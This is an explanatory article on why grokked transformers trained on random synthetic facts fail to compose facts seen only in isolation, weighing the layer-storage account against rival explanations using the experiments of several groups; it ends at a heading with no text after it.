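# Why grokked transformers fail to compose facts seen only in isolation: the layer-storage explanation and its rivals

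## The task, the data and the failure

Two-hop composition is the task of answering a question by combining two facts learned in training. For example, a model that has learned who Nora's mentor is and where that person was born should be able to give the birthplace of Nora's mentor. Large language models often fail at this when they have to answer without writing out the intermediate step, even when they answer both component questions correctly. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap, and *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that it does not shrink as models grow.

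It is hard to use large pretrained models to find out why transformers fail to compose facts. Their training text is vast and mostly undisclosed, so a correct answer may come from reasoning or from a training sentence that contained it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial, random facts, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned to chain facts and could do so in new combinations, but they failed on chains of two facts that they had seen only in isolation. Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to where in the network a fact is available, and since 2025 several groups have tested, amended or disputed that explanation.

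### Layers, positions and stored facts

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In most of the experiments described here, every entity and every relation is a single token, so the question about the birthplace of Nora's mentor consists of the three tokens "Nora", "mentor" and "birthplace". The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the main model of Wang and colleagues) and then revises these vectors in a fixed series of layers. Each layer has its own weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The vector that a layer produces at a given token is a hidden state, identified by its layer and position, e.g. "layer 5, at the position of mentor".

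In each layer, attention brings information into a position from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In a decoder-only transformer such as GPT-2, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the hidden state at the final position and predicts the token with the highest score. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

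The hidden states at Nora and at mentor are therefore the same whether or not birthplace comes next, because neither position can access later tokens. The model processes the beginning of the two-hop question exactly as it processes the question of who Nora's mentor is. The layers also run in order, so layer 6 works on the output of layer 5 and cannot send a result back to layer 2 for another lookup. A model that looks up the mentor and then the mentor's birthplace has to complete the first lookup while there are still layers left for the second.

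A model can get a fact from its prompt or from its weights. If the fact is in the prompt, e.g. in a document that the user has pasted above the question, attention can fetch it. If the model learned the fact in training, it is stored in the weights. In the slides for *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues use the term "parametric memory" for facts and rules stored in the weights. Their composition experiments involve only this kind of memory, because the whole input is three tokens long and both facts have to come from the weights.

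The model must also answer without first writing out the mentor's name. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines implicit reasoning as solving a multi-hop task in a single forward pass, without generating the intermediate steps as text (chain of thought). Writing out the mentor's name would make the task easier, because the name would become part of the input and only a question about one fact would remain.

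Grokking is generalization that appears only when training continues long after the model fits its training data. A model that is right on every training example but wrong on new ones has overfitted, and there is ordinarily little reason to train it further. Wang and colleagues credit Power and colleagues with discovering that, on small algorithmic tasks, accuracy on new examples can still rise much later. A transformer's failure to generalize is therefore weak evidence that it cannot learn something, unless it was trained long enough for grokking to occur.

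### Atomic facts, two-hop facts and the split

An atomic fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Nora, mentor, Pavel). The model receives the subject and the relation and has to predict the object. A two-hop fact joins two atomic facts in which the object of one is the subject of the other. For all entities h, b and t and all relations r1 and r2, the composition rule is:

(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) ⟹ (h, r1, r2, t)

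Here h is the head entity, t is the tail entity, and b is the bridge entity, which ends one fact and begins the other. The first hop is the lookup from h and r1 to b, and the second is the lookup from b and r2 to t. The query contains h, r1 and r2 but not b. For example, the rule combines (Nora, mentor, Pavel) and (Pavel, birthplace, Turku) into (Nora, mentor, birthplace, Turku), so a model that receives "Nora, mentor, birthplace" has to answer "Turku".

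The experiment depends on dividing the atomic facts into two groups. An in-distribution (ID) fact appears in training both on its own and as part of two-hop training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) fact appears in training only on its own, in the same format as an ID fact on its own. The two facts about Nora and Pavel are ID facts, and (Ines, mentor, Oskar) and (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds) will serve as examples of OOD facts.

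| Query | Answer | Type | Place in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, mentor | Pavel | ID fact | in training, alone and within chains |
| Pavel, birthplace | Turku | ID fact | in training, alone and within chains |
| Nora, mentor, birthplace | Turku | ID two-hop fact | test only |
| Ines, mentor | Oskar | OOD fact | in training, alone only |
| Oskar, birthplace | Leeds | OOD fact | in training, alone only |
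| Ines, mentor, birthplace | Leeds | OOD two-hop fact | test only |

Neither two-hop query in the table occurs in training, but the model has trained on other chains containing the facts needed for the Nora query. For instance, it may have trained on "Vera, brother, birthplace", where Vera's brother is Pavel, and so have already used Pavel's birthplace as a second hop. It has never used Oskar's birthplace this way in training.

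The model sees the out-of-distribution (OOD) facts in training, and their content is no different in kind from that of in-distribution (ID) facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), who adapted the data-generating code of Wang and colleagues, state in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that ID and OOD facts share the same entities and relations. Oskar can therefore appear in ID facts too, such as (Nora, neighbour, Oskar) and (Oskar, employer, Halden Press), and he may then be the bridge entity in the training example "Nora, neighbour, employer". Birthplace is likewise the second relation in many training examples. But the model never sees a training chain that uses the fact (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds).

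ID test queries show whether the model has learned the composition rule or only memorized its training chains, while OOD test queries show whether it can apply that rule to any fact it has learned, an ability Wang and colleagues call systematicity. Chains can also mix an ID fact with an OOD fact, in either order, but the original study built its OOD test from pairs of OOD facts. Its OOD score alone therefore does not show which of the two lookups fails.

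### The experiment of 2024

Wang and colleagues generated a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, each with a different relation and a randomly chosen entity as its object. An entity can be the subject of one fact and the object of another, so Turku in the running example would also have 20 facts of its own. The example uses names for convenience, but the entities in the data are arbitrary symbols, so common sense doesn't help in guessing an answer.

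The graph contains 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts. A random 95/5 split makes 38,000 of them ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Since every fact ends in an entity with 20 facts of its own, there are 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 possible two-hop chains. About 722,000 of these (0.95 × 0.95 of the total) join two ID facts, and only about one in 400 joins two OOD facts.

All 40,000 atomic facts go into training, together with a random selection of the ID chains. The size of that selection is the main setting of the experiment, which Wang and colleagues express as a ratio:

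φ = (number of two-hop training examples) / (number of ID atomic facts)

At φ = 7.2, the setting of the headline result, there are 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-hop training examples, the same number that Ye and colleagues give for their dataset. These examples cover about 38% of all ID chains. On average, an ID fact is the first half of 7.2 training chains and the second half of another 7.2, while OOD facts appear in no training chains.

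The model is a standard GPT-2-style decoder-only transformer with eight layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads (parallel attention operations within each layer). It trains on batches of 512 examples and learns to predict only the last token of each, which is the object of an atomic fact or the tail entity of a chain. Ordinary language models train on every token, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, caution that findings from answer-only training may not hold for them. However, training only on the answer simplifies the experiment, because the only thing to measure is whether the answer is right.

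After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data, with accuracy above 99% on both the atomic facts and the two-hop training examples. Its accuracy on ID test queries had not exceeded 9.2% by then, a gap typical of overfitting. Wang and colleagues kept training the model, and its accuracy on ID test queries continued to rise, becoming almost perfect after roughly 700,000 steps, around 50 times as many as it had needed to fit the training data.

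Accuracy on OOD queries did not rise at all, even when Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps, about 140 times the period needed to fit the training data. With 313,600 training examples and batches of 512, that is more than 3,000 passes through the data, each including facts like (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds).

Missing knowledge cannot explain this failure. The OOD facts are part of the training data and are included in the model's accuracy of over 99% on atomic facts. At that accuracy, the model gets at most 400 of the 40,000 facts wrong. Even if all 400 were OOD facts, which is improbable, it would still recall 1,600 of the 2,000, and it would recall both halves of about 64% of the OOD chains if the errors were spread evenly across the OOD facts. A model that could combine the facts it recalled would then score far above zero. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang,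 Wang and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with a model of the same depth and width, also reports that the failure occurs despite correct atomic knowledge.

In the running example, the model gives Oskar as Ines's mentor and Leeds as Oskar's birthplace. It has also learned to combine mentor with birthplace, since it gives Turku for the Nora query, which it had never seen. Yet it does not give Leeds as the birthplace of Ines's mentor.

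### Other ratios, sizes and tokens

A result from one small model on one dataset could depend on the particular settings, and Wang and colleagues varied several of them. They first tried six values of the ratio φ between 3.6 and 18.0. Higher ratios made ID generalization come sooner. At φ = 18.0, the model reached 96.7% on ID test queries before it had finished fitting the training data, so the long delay typical of grokking almost disappeared. OOD accuracy stayed at zero for every ratio, even at φ = 18.0, where the 18.0 × 38,000 = 684,000 examples covered about 95% of all the chains that the ID facts allow.

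More data of the same kind made no difference either. With φ fixed at 9.0, Wang and colleagues compared graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The largest has 200,000 atomic facts and 1.71 million two-hop training examples. The lag between fitting the training examples and answering ID test queries, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Earlier work had linked grokking to a critical amount of training data. Wang and colleagues concluded that the makeup of the data matters, rather than the amount, including the ratio of chains to single facts.

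There is less evidence on model size. Wang and colleagues also trained models with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, at three values of φ. The larger models converged in fewer steps and otherwise behaved like the small one. But their curves in the conference version end at about 30,000 steps or earlier, against 2 million for the main run, so a large model could still change very late in training. Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on their version of the task. They report its accuracy only for queries whose second fact is an ID fact, so their run does not show whether a larger model can compose facts when the second was seen only in isolation.

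In the last variation, Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first name and a last name, to imitate real names, which usually consist of several tokens, some of them shared between people. They kept φ at 12.6. In the most extreme case, 2,000 entities shared 50 first names and 50 last names, so each name belonged to 40 entities. ID generalization came later when more entities shared each name, but it always came, while OOD accuracy was again zero.

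Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively repeat their runs with different random seeds, although preliminary checks suggested that the results were robust to randomness. Replications by others make up for much of this. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on chains of two OOD facts stayed near chance throughout training (chance is one in 2,000, or 0.05%, in a graph of the original size). Their paper uses φ differently, for the proportion of ID to OOD facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller and denser graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, in which every entity has every relation, and trained at φ = 12.6. Their OOD accuracy also stayed near zero with the original form of training data.

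Zhang and Chen's experiments fit the pattern less neatly. They used two separate graphs of 500 entities each and took all two-hop training examples from one of them, so no entity in the other graph served as a bridge. An ordinary eight-layer transformer with a width of 256 never answered more than 1.2% of the queries about that other graph correctly. But its accuracy on ID test queries also stayed below 32%, so it had not properly learned to compose even the facts it had practised with. One likely reason is that the training data contained only two chains per ID fact, fewer than at the lowest ratio Wang and colleagues tried. A low OOD score from such a model is weak evidence about the failure at issue here, in which a model composes one set of known facts almost perfectly and another set not at all.

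## Which hop fails, and for which facts

Wang and colleagues built every OOD test query from two OOD facts, so a failure on "Ines, mentor, birthplace" could come from either lookup. Some later studies kept this design. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, pairs two OOD facts in each of its nearly 2,000 OOD queries, and Venuto and Venuto also build their OOD test from such pairs.

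Chains that combine an ID fact with an OOD fact can test the two lookups separately. In the original graph, 5% of facts are OOD, so about 38,000 of the 800,000 chains (0.05 × 0.95 of the total) begin with an OOD fact and end with an ID fact, and about as many have the opposite order.

### Four types of query

Ye and colleagues tested all four combinations of ID and OOD facts. They named each combination with two letters, one for each hop in order, using I for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact. The running example has a query of each type, because (Nora, neighbour, Oskar) and (Oskar, employer, Halden Press) are ID facts.

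| Query | Answer | First fact | Second fact | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, mentor, birthplace | Turku | ID | ID | II | succeeds first |
| Ines, mentor, employer | Halden Press | OOD | ID | OI | succeeds much later |
| Nora, neighbour, birthplace | Leeds | ID | OOD | IO | stays near zero |
| Ines, mentor, birthplace | Leeds | OOD | OOD | OO | stays near zero |

The model first fitted its training data, then learned to answer new II queries. It began to answer OI queries only after considerably more training. It never learned to answer IO or OO queries, although Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks of training.

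Zhang and colleagues repeated the four-way test and found the same order. Their standard model reached perfect accuracy on II queries and over 80% on OI queries, but its accuracy on IO and OO queries was still almost zero after 3.5 million steps. Each step used 1,024 examples on each of four processors, so the run made about 46,000 passes through the training data, about 14 times as many as Wang and colleagues' longest run. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help.

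The OI and OO queries in the table begin with the same two tokens, "Ines, mentor", so the hidden states at those positions are identical. When the model answers "Halden Press" to the OI query, it must have retrieved Oskar in a form that a second lookup can use. It has the same information about Oskar when it fails to answer "Leeds" to the OO query, so the failure must arise in the second hop. The IO query also supports this, because the model was trained on chains that include Nora's neighbour but still can't go on to Oskar's birthplace.

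Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three-hop chains, in a smaller graph of 1,000 entities and 100 relations with 20% OOD facts. Of the eight possible sequences of ID and OOD facts, the model learned only two: three ID facts, and an OOD fact followed by two ID facts. It failed whenever an OOD fact came second or third, even if the last fact was ID, so the problem isn't specific to the last lookup.

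Pretrained language models show signs of a similar asymmetry. Venuto and Venuto cite work by Yang and colleagues in which evidence of the first lookup grew stronger in larger models, while performance on the second hardly changed. This pattern fits the results from small models but can't confirm them, because nobody knows which facts a pretrained model has seen in chains.

### When an OOD fact works as a first hop

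Success on OI queries depends on the proportion of ID facts in the training data. Ye and colleagues compared models trained with ID/OOD splits of 0.8/0.2, 0.5/0.5 and 0.3/0.7. All three models learned II queries, but only the model with 80% ID facts learned OI queries. The second fact of an OI query is an ID fact in every split, so the two failures probably occur at the first hop. Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to how the model represents the bridge entity, which they also use to explain why OI success comes late.

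This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the proportion of ID facts. Ye and colleagues kept the total number of facts and the ratio of training chains to ID facts constant, so the number of chains fell with the number of ID facts. The 0.3/0.7 model had three-eighths as many training chains as the 0.8/0.2 model, and each entity served as a bridge correspondingly less often. Either change could have prevented success on OI queries. The two other models might also have learned these queries eventually, since they take a long time to learn even under favourable conditions.

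When Ye and colleagues removed all isolated ID facts from training but kept the chains and the isolated OOD facts, accuracy on OI queries stayed near chance. Their larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to answer OI queries, but its accuracy fluctuated widely. These two runs are further evidence that models can learn to use an OOD fact as a first hop but do not always do so. Neither group saw a standard model learn to use one as a second hop.

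### Removing facts from the second-hop role

Unlike ID facts, OOD facts never begin or end a training chain. The model also sees them much less often. At φ = 7.2, an ID fact occurs on average 15.4 times in each pass through the data, alone or in chains, while an OOD fact occurs once. Any of these three differences could in principle cause the failure on IO queries.

To find out which one matters, Ye and colleagues selected some ID facts and removed every training chain that used them as second hops. For (Pavel, birthplace, Turku), they would delete "Vera, brother, birthplace" and every other training chain that ends with Pavel's birthplace, but keep chains that begin with that fact, such as "Pavel, birthplace, mayor".

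The experiment used two training sets. The first contained only chains, and the second was the full set, which also included the selected facts in isolation. With each set, the model failed on test queries that needed a selected fact as the second hop. It could still use the selected facts as first hops, and its performance on other queries did not suffer.

In the full training set, a selected fact would still occur about eight times per pass, on its own and at the beginning of chains, so neither rarity nor a complete absence from chains can explain the failure. Like the OOD facts, the selected facts never served as second hops in training. Ye and colleagues give neither the number of selected facts nor the accuracy on the affected queries, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But the result agrees with the near-zero IO accuracy that two groups have measured.

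Before removing any second hops from the training set without isolated facts, Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on it learned to answer new II queries, though later than a model that also saw the ID facts in isolation. Seeing a fact in isolation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn to use it as a second hop.

Ye and colleagues call this requirement a "query-level training match". The model needs to have seen the test query's final fact at the end of some other chain, as "Vera, brother, birthplace" provides for "Nora, mentor, birthplace". It does not need to have seen the test query itself, and all II test queries are new.

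The amount of this practice also affects how soon the model succeeds. Ye and colleagues took a model partway through ID generalization, at about 50% test accuracy, and grouped the second facts of the test queries by the number of training chains that ended with them. Accuracy was higher for facts that had ended more chains. (The text of the paper describes the test queries as II and the caption of the graph calls them OI, but the second fact is an ID fact in both.)

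This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment. The counts varied by chance, and a fact about Pavel can end more chains if many other facts lead to Pavel. Part of the effect may come from how often the bridge entity appears in training, rather than from training on chains that end with that particular fact. The removal experiment largely avoids this problem because it excludes individual facts while their subjects can still serve as bridges in other chains.

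### Why ordinary ID tests miss the problem

Training includes only about 38% of the ID chains, so chance could leave some ID facts unpractised as second hops. If a model can use only practised facts in that role, II queries that need the unpractised ones might also fail. A rough calculation, which does not come from the papers, shows that such facts are rare.

At φ = 7.2, each ID fact is the second hop of 7.2 training chains on average. Because the facts have random objects and the training chains are a random selection, the number of chains that end with a given fact approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. The probability of a count of zero is then e^(−7.2), and the expected number of ID facts without practice is:

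38,000 × e^(−7.2) ≈ 38,000 × 0.00075 ≈ 28

These 28 facts would be the second hop in only about two of 3,000 II test queries, so a model could get both wrong and still score 99.9%. Near-perfect ID accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model can use any fact it knows as a second hop, or only the facts it has practised there. Using OOD facts, or deliberately removing facts from the second-hop role, makes the unpractised group large enough to measure.

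The expected number of ID facts that lack practice falls exponentially as the ratio φ rises. At φ = 3.6, the lowest value that Wang and colleagues tried, e^(−3.6) is about 2.7%, so roughly 1,040 of the 38,000 ID facts would lack practice and ID accuracy could not rise much above 97%. At two chains per fact, the ratio in Zhang and Chen's experiments, about 14% would lack practice, which would still allow an ID accuracy of about 86%. Their ordinary transformer stays below 32%, so missing practice of this kind can account for only a small part of the shortfall.

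### The fact or the entity

In the data of Wang and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues, an entity such as Oskar is on average the subject of 19 ID facts and one OOD fact, so the failure is unlikely to come from an inability to reason about unfamiliar entities.

On average, each of the 2,000 entities is the bridge in about 137 of the 273,600 training chains, and each of the 200 relations comes second in about 1,370. The model therefore fails on particular facts rather than particular entities or relations. When it fails on "Nora, neighbour, birthplace", for example, it has trained on many chains with Oskar as the bridge and many with birthplace as the second relation, but none with both.

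Some papers describe the failure in terms of entities instead of facts. Zhang and Chen summarize Wang and colleagues' result as a failure on questions whose bridge entity never served as a bridge in training. That description fits Zhang and Chen's own data but not the 2024 random split, in which practically every entity served as a bridge. Zhang and Chen took their two-graph design from *DiscoLoop* (2026). No fact from the graph used for OOD queries appears in a training chain, so the design can't show whether a failure on those queries comes from the unfamiliar bridge entity or the unpractised fact.

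*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for an entity-level limit. Instead of arbitrary symbols, it used English sentences, in generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For half of the people, the exposed group, most versions of the pretraining text also contained two-hop statements, e.g. that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. For the held-out half, the text contained only biographies made up of single facts.

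Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) from scratch on these texts. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. They supplemented the biographies in nine ways, varying whether the text used sentences or structured triples and whether it named the bridge entity. The best version reached 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about exposed people, but no version exceeded 2% on the held-out group.

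In many of these runs, the model also answered fewer single-fact questions correctly about held-out people, which could account for part of the difference. A run with a Llama-style model of the same size largely avoids this problem. That model correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only 1% of two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people. Karmim and colleagues also separately examined the two-hop questions for which GPT-2 had answered both component questions correctly. GPT-2 answered up to 60% of these two-hop questions correctly for exposed people and none for held-out people.

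These results show that the failure extends beyond artificial symbols. Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to chains in pretraining is necessary, and suggest that it teaches the model associations specific to entities rather than a reusable way of composing facts. The evidence for necessity is strong in their setting, but it does not show whether the associations are specific to entities or to individual facts. A person's friends and enemies always belong to the same half of the population as that person, so a held-out person never appears in a training chain in any role. The experiment has no queries that combine people from both halves, and no facts about exposed people that the model knows but that were deliberately never used as second hops in training. Both accounts therefore predict the near-zero score.

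The success with exposed people is also hard to interpret. The test quarter is new to the model in fine-tuning, but the pretraining text includes two-hop statements about the population it belongs to. Some correct answers may therefore repeat those statements rather than combine facts in a new way. On three-hop questions, accuracy was at most 2% for exposed people as well.

Ye and colleagues' results favour the narrower, fact-level account, because the bridge entities in their failing queries had served as bridges in many other chains. Having served as a bridge may be necessary, since otherwise none of the entity's facts can have been a second hop, but it is not sufficient. A version of the removal experiment with biographies could test whether this also holds in natural language. The pretraining text could state the birthplaces of people's friends in two-hop form but never state some of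 those friends' employers that way. The model should be able to answer new questions about the withheld employers if it is enough for the entity to have served as a bridge, but should fail on them, even when it knows both the friend and where that friend works, if the fact itself must have been a second hop.

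## How the storage account explains the failure

A model may know a fact in isolation, and may even be able to use it as a first hop, but it fails to use the fact as a second hop if no training chain ended with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the network stores each fact. On their account, the lower layers store every fact, while the upper layers store a second copy of only those facts that training chains used as second hops. For "Nora, neighbour, birthplace", the lower layers find that Nora's neighbour is Oskar. The upper layers then have to supply Oskar's birthplace, but they have no copy of that fact. *DiscoLoop* calls this the "depth-local storage" issue.

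Wang and colleagues measured how the trained model processes a chain, but they inferred which facts its upper layers lack.

### Logit lens and causal tracing

Wang and colleagues analysed a model trained at φ = 9.0 on the graph of 2,000 entities. They examined its hidden states on 300 random two-hop training examples, using checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from throughout training.

The logit lens translates a hidden state from an earlier layer into tokens by scoring it the way the model scores its last layer's state. It applies the model's final normalization to the state and multiplies the result by the output embedding matrix, which has one vector per token, to give each token a score, or logit. If Pavel has the highest score at layer 5, at the position of "mentor", the state there contains Pavel in a form the output layer can read. A low score is less informative, because the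 state might represent Pavel in some other form.

A state can also contain Pavel without affecting the answer. Causal tracing tests for an effect by replacing the state. Take the training chain "Vera, brother, birthplace", whose answer is Turku because Vera's brother is Pavel. A test of layer 5 at the position of "brother" has three steps:

1. In the normal run, the model processes the original query and predicts Turku. The researchers record its hidden states.
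2. In the perturbed run, they replace the token at the tested position with a random token of the same type that leads to a different answer. "Vera, dentist, birthplace" might give Porto, for example. They record the hidden states again.
3. In the intervention, they return to the original query but replace the layer 5 state at the tested position with the one from the perturbed run. The model computes the remaining layers as usual, and the researchers check whether it still predicts Turku.

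The causal strength is the fraction of examples in which the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues measured it for layers 1 to 7 at all three positions. The model answers its training chains correctly throughout grokking, so every normal run gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced whole tokens, rather than perturbing the input with random noise as some earlier studies had, to keep the perturbed inputs similar to those the model had trained on.

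The measure counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the new answer is Porto. A high value therefore shows that the answer depends on a state, but not what the state contains. The logit lens provides evidence on that.

### The two-stage circuit

In this kind of research, a circuit is the set of hidden states and connections through which a model computes an answer. Wang and colleagues began with nine states, one for each of the three positions at layers 0 (the input), 5 and 8 (the output).

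They then removed whatever the answer did not depend on. The layer 8 states at the first two positions cannot influence the prediction, which the model makes at the third. Replacing the layer 5 state at the head entity had little effect in the grokked model. Changing the head entity or the first relation did not affect the layer 5 state at the second relation, so they removed those connections too. This left the three inputs, two layer 5 states and the output.

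For "Nora, mentor, birthplace", the remaining circuit works in two stages:

- In the lower layers, the model combines "Nora" and "mentor" to retrieve Pavel, whom it represents at the position of "mentor" in layer 5. Meanwhile the relation "birthplace" passes up to layer 5 at its own position, without any influence from the other two tokens.
- In the upper layers, the model combines Pavel with "birthplace" and produces Turku at the final position.

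Zhang and colleagues found the same division when they applied the logit lens to their model, trained at φ = 7.2. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above layer 5, at the position of the second relation, the probability of that relation fell and the probability of the final answer rose. Across the stages of training they analyzed, the transition layer shifted only early on, while the model was still memorizing. Both groups used eight-layer models of the same width, so there is no reason to expect the division at layer 5 in a model of another depth.

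The first stage appeared before the second. Wang and colleagues found a strong trace of the bridge entity at layer 5 from the start of grokking, when the model had just fitted its training data, but replacing that state hardly changed the answer then. During grokking, that state's effect on the answer grew, and the second relation also became easier to read at its own position in layer 5. They concluded that the model at first mostly memorized its training chains, associating the three input tokens directly with the answer, and that the second hop formed gradually in the upper layers.

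### Why the upper layers would lack OOD facts

The argument from this circuit to the failure on OOD facts has five steps:

1. The two lookups happen at different depths, because the second needs the result of the first.
2. Each layer has its own weights. A fact that the model can use in both hops therefore needs two copies, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers.
3. Training produces an upper copy only if that copy helps to predict a training answer. An upper copy of (Pavel, birthplace, Turku) helps with every training chain that ends in Pavel's birthplace. An upper copy of (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds) helps with none, because the lower copy already answers the isolated query.
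4. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, works against any storage that doesn't help with the training data.
5. The upper layers therefore end up without a copy of (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds), and the second hop fails.

The facts are random, so the model could not infer Oskar's birthplace from other facts in its upper layers. Without a training signal, nothing would put this fact there, and the third step might explain its absence even without weight decay. Weight decay matters more for explaining why the model abandons memorization.

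For that explanation, Wang and colleagues compare the number of facts that each solution has to store, as a rough measure of its complexity. A memorizing model stores every isolated fact and every training chain. A model that composes facts stores all isolated facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a copy of those that occur as second hops. At φ = 7.2, the counts are:

Memorizing everything: 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600

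Two copies, without upper copies of OOD facts: 40,000 + about 38,000 = about 78,000

Two copies of every fact: 40,000 + 40,000 = 80,000

The two-copy solution needs only about a quarter of the storage, so weight decay and the tendency of training towards simpler solutions favour it in the long run. Adding upper copies of the 2,000 OOD facts would increase its storage by less than 3%. The model has room for them, since it fitted all 313,600 training items before it learned to compose. Training does not produce these copies because they would not improve any training prediction.

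The same calculation accounts for two of the results on grokking in general. The advantage of the two-copy solution increases with φ:

| φ | Items to memorize | Items in the two-copy solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 176,800 | about 77,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | about 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | about 78,000 | 9.3 |

This fits the finding that ID generalization comes sooner at higher ratios. If the graph grows while φ stays constant, both counts grow in proportion, which fits the finding that more data of the same kind made no difference. Wang and colleagues also varied weight decay at φ = 9.0. ID generalization came sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker, as the explanation predicts.

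These results support the explanation of why the model moves from memorizing to composing. They do not test whether its upper layers lack the OOD facts, because a model that stored every fact twice would have almost the same advantage over memorization.

A program could solve the task by looking up facts twice in a single table. A standard transformer can't do this because its lower and upper layers have separate weights, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to this design. They report that OOD composition becomes possible when the lower and upper layers share weights.

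### Predictions for the four types of query

The account makes a definite prediction for each combination of ID and OOD facts, because the lower layers use only the first fact and the upper layers use only the second.

| Type | Query | Lower layers retrieve | Upper layers must retrieve | Upper copy available | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Nora, mentor, birthplace | Pavel | Turku | yes, from chains such as "Vera, brother, birthplace" | success |
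| OI | Ines, mentor, employer | Oskar | Halden Press | yes, from chains such as "Nora, neighbour, employer" | success at the same time as II |
| IO | Nora, neighbour, birthplace | Oskar | Leeds | no | failure |
| OO | Ines, mentor, birthplace | Oskar | Leeds | no | failure |

In the II query, the upper layers do the same work whether Pavel was reached as Vera's brother, as in training, or as Nora's mentor, as in the test. In the OI query, the task from layer 5 onwards is the same as in the training chain about the employer of Nora's neighbour. The IO and OO queries also bring Oskar to layer 5, but the upper layers were never trained to produce Leeds from Oskar and "birthplace".

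The failures match what Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues observed. The account also fits the removal experiment, in which Ye and colleagues deleted all training chains that ended with certain ID facts. The remaining examples still used those facts in the lower layers, but none required a copy in the upper layers. A three-hop chain needs another lookup in deeper layers, and so another copy. This agrees with their finding that the model could use an OOD fact only in the first of the three positions.

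The storage account doesn't explain why OI queries succeed so late. Once the model answers II queries reliably, its upper layers can retrieve Halden Press from Oskar and "employer". It had already memorized who Ines's mentor is when it fitted its training data. On the storage account, the model has nothing left to learn to answer the OI query, yet OI queries start to succeed only after considerably more training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), whose experiments used the logit lens and included transformers with shared parameters, describes a similar sequence. The reasoning path forms early for ID facts, and grokking then gradually extends it to OOD facts. This describes the delay but doesn't explain why the path doesn't work immediately for every fact the model has memorized.

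The storage account could explain the delay if the model at first retrieved OOD facts too late in the network. An isolated query only needs an answer by layer 8, so the model could retrieve Oskar for "Ines, mentor" in layer 6 or 7 and still be right on every training example. Only chains require the first lookup to finish by about layer 5, and no training chain begins with an OOD fact. Retrieval of these facts might then move slowly to the lower layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 contains the bridge entity in OOD queries, but did not report when in training it first appears there. Ye and colleagues favour a different explanation, that layer 5 represents the bridge entity early enough but in a form that varies with the first fact. Both explanations add to the storage account, because the number of stored copies alone does not explain why OI queries lag.

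### A task with both lookups at the same depth

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on a comparison task, which involves comparing two entities on an attribute. Given "age", "Nora" and "Pavel", the answer would be "younger", "contemporary" or "older". The data had 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, and each entity had one of 20 possible values, chosen at random, for each attribute. Of the resulting 20,000 facts, 90% were ID and 10% were OOD. Training comparisons took the place of training chains.

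The model again generalized to new ID comparisons only through grokking, but this time it also learned to compare entities when both facts were OOD.

The circuit explains the difference because neither lookup depends on the result of the other. Pavel's age can be found without knowing Nora's. By layer 5, the model has retrieved one value at each entity's position, and changing the first entity does not affect the state at the second. The upper layers then compare the two values and select one of the three answers. Wang and colleagues infer that a single copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough, so it doesn't matter that the OOD facts have no copy in the upper layers.

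The comparison result rules out the simplest alternative, that a standard transformer can recall a fact seen in isolation but can never reason with it. It is weaker evidence that the upper layers lack the fact. Each attribute has only 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of values, and the upper layers can learn to handle them from ID comparisons. Once the lower layers have retrieved an OOD fact's value, the upper layers therefore have nothing new to handle. In the composition task, they have to process a combination, such as Oskar and "birthplace", that no training chain required. Any explanation that places the failure in the second lookup would predict this contrast, whether the upper layers lack the fact or cannot use the bridge entity to reach it.

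### The missing copy is an inference

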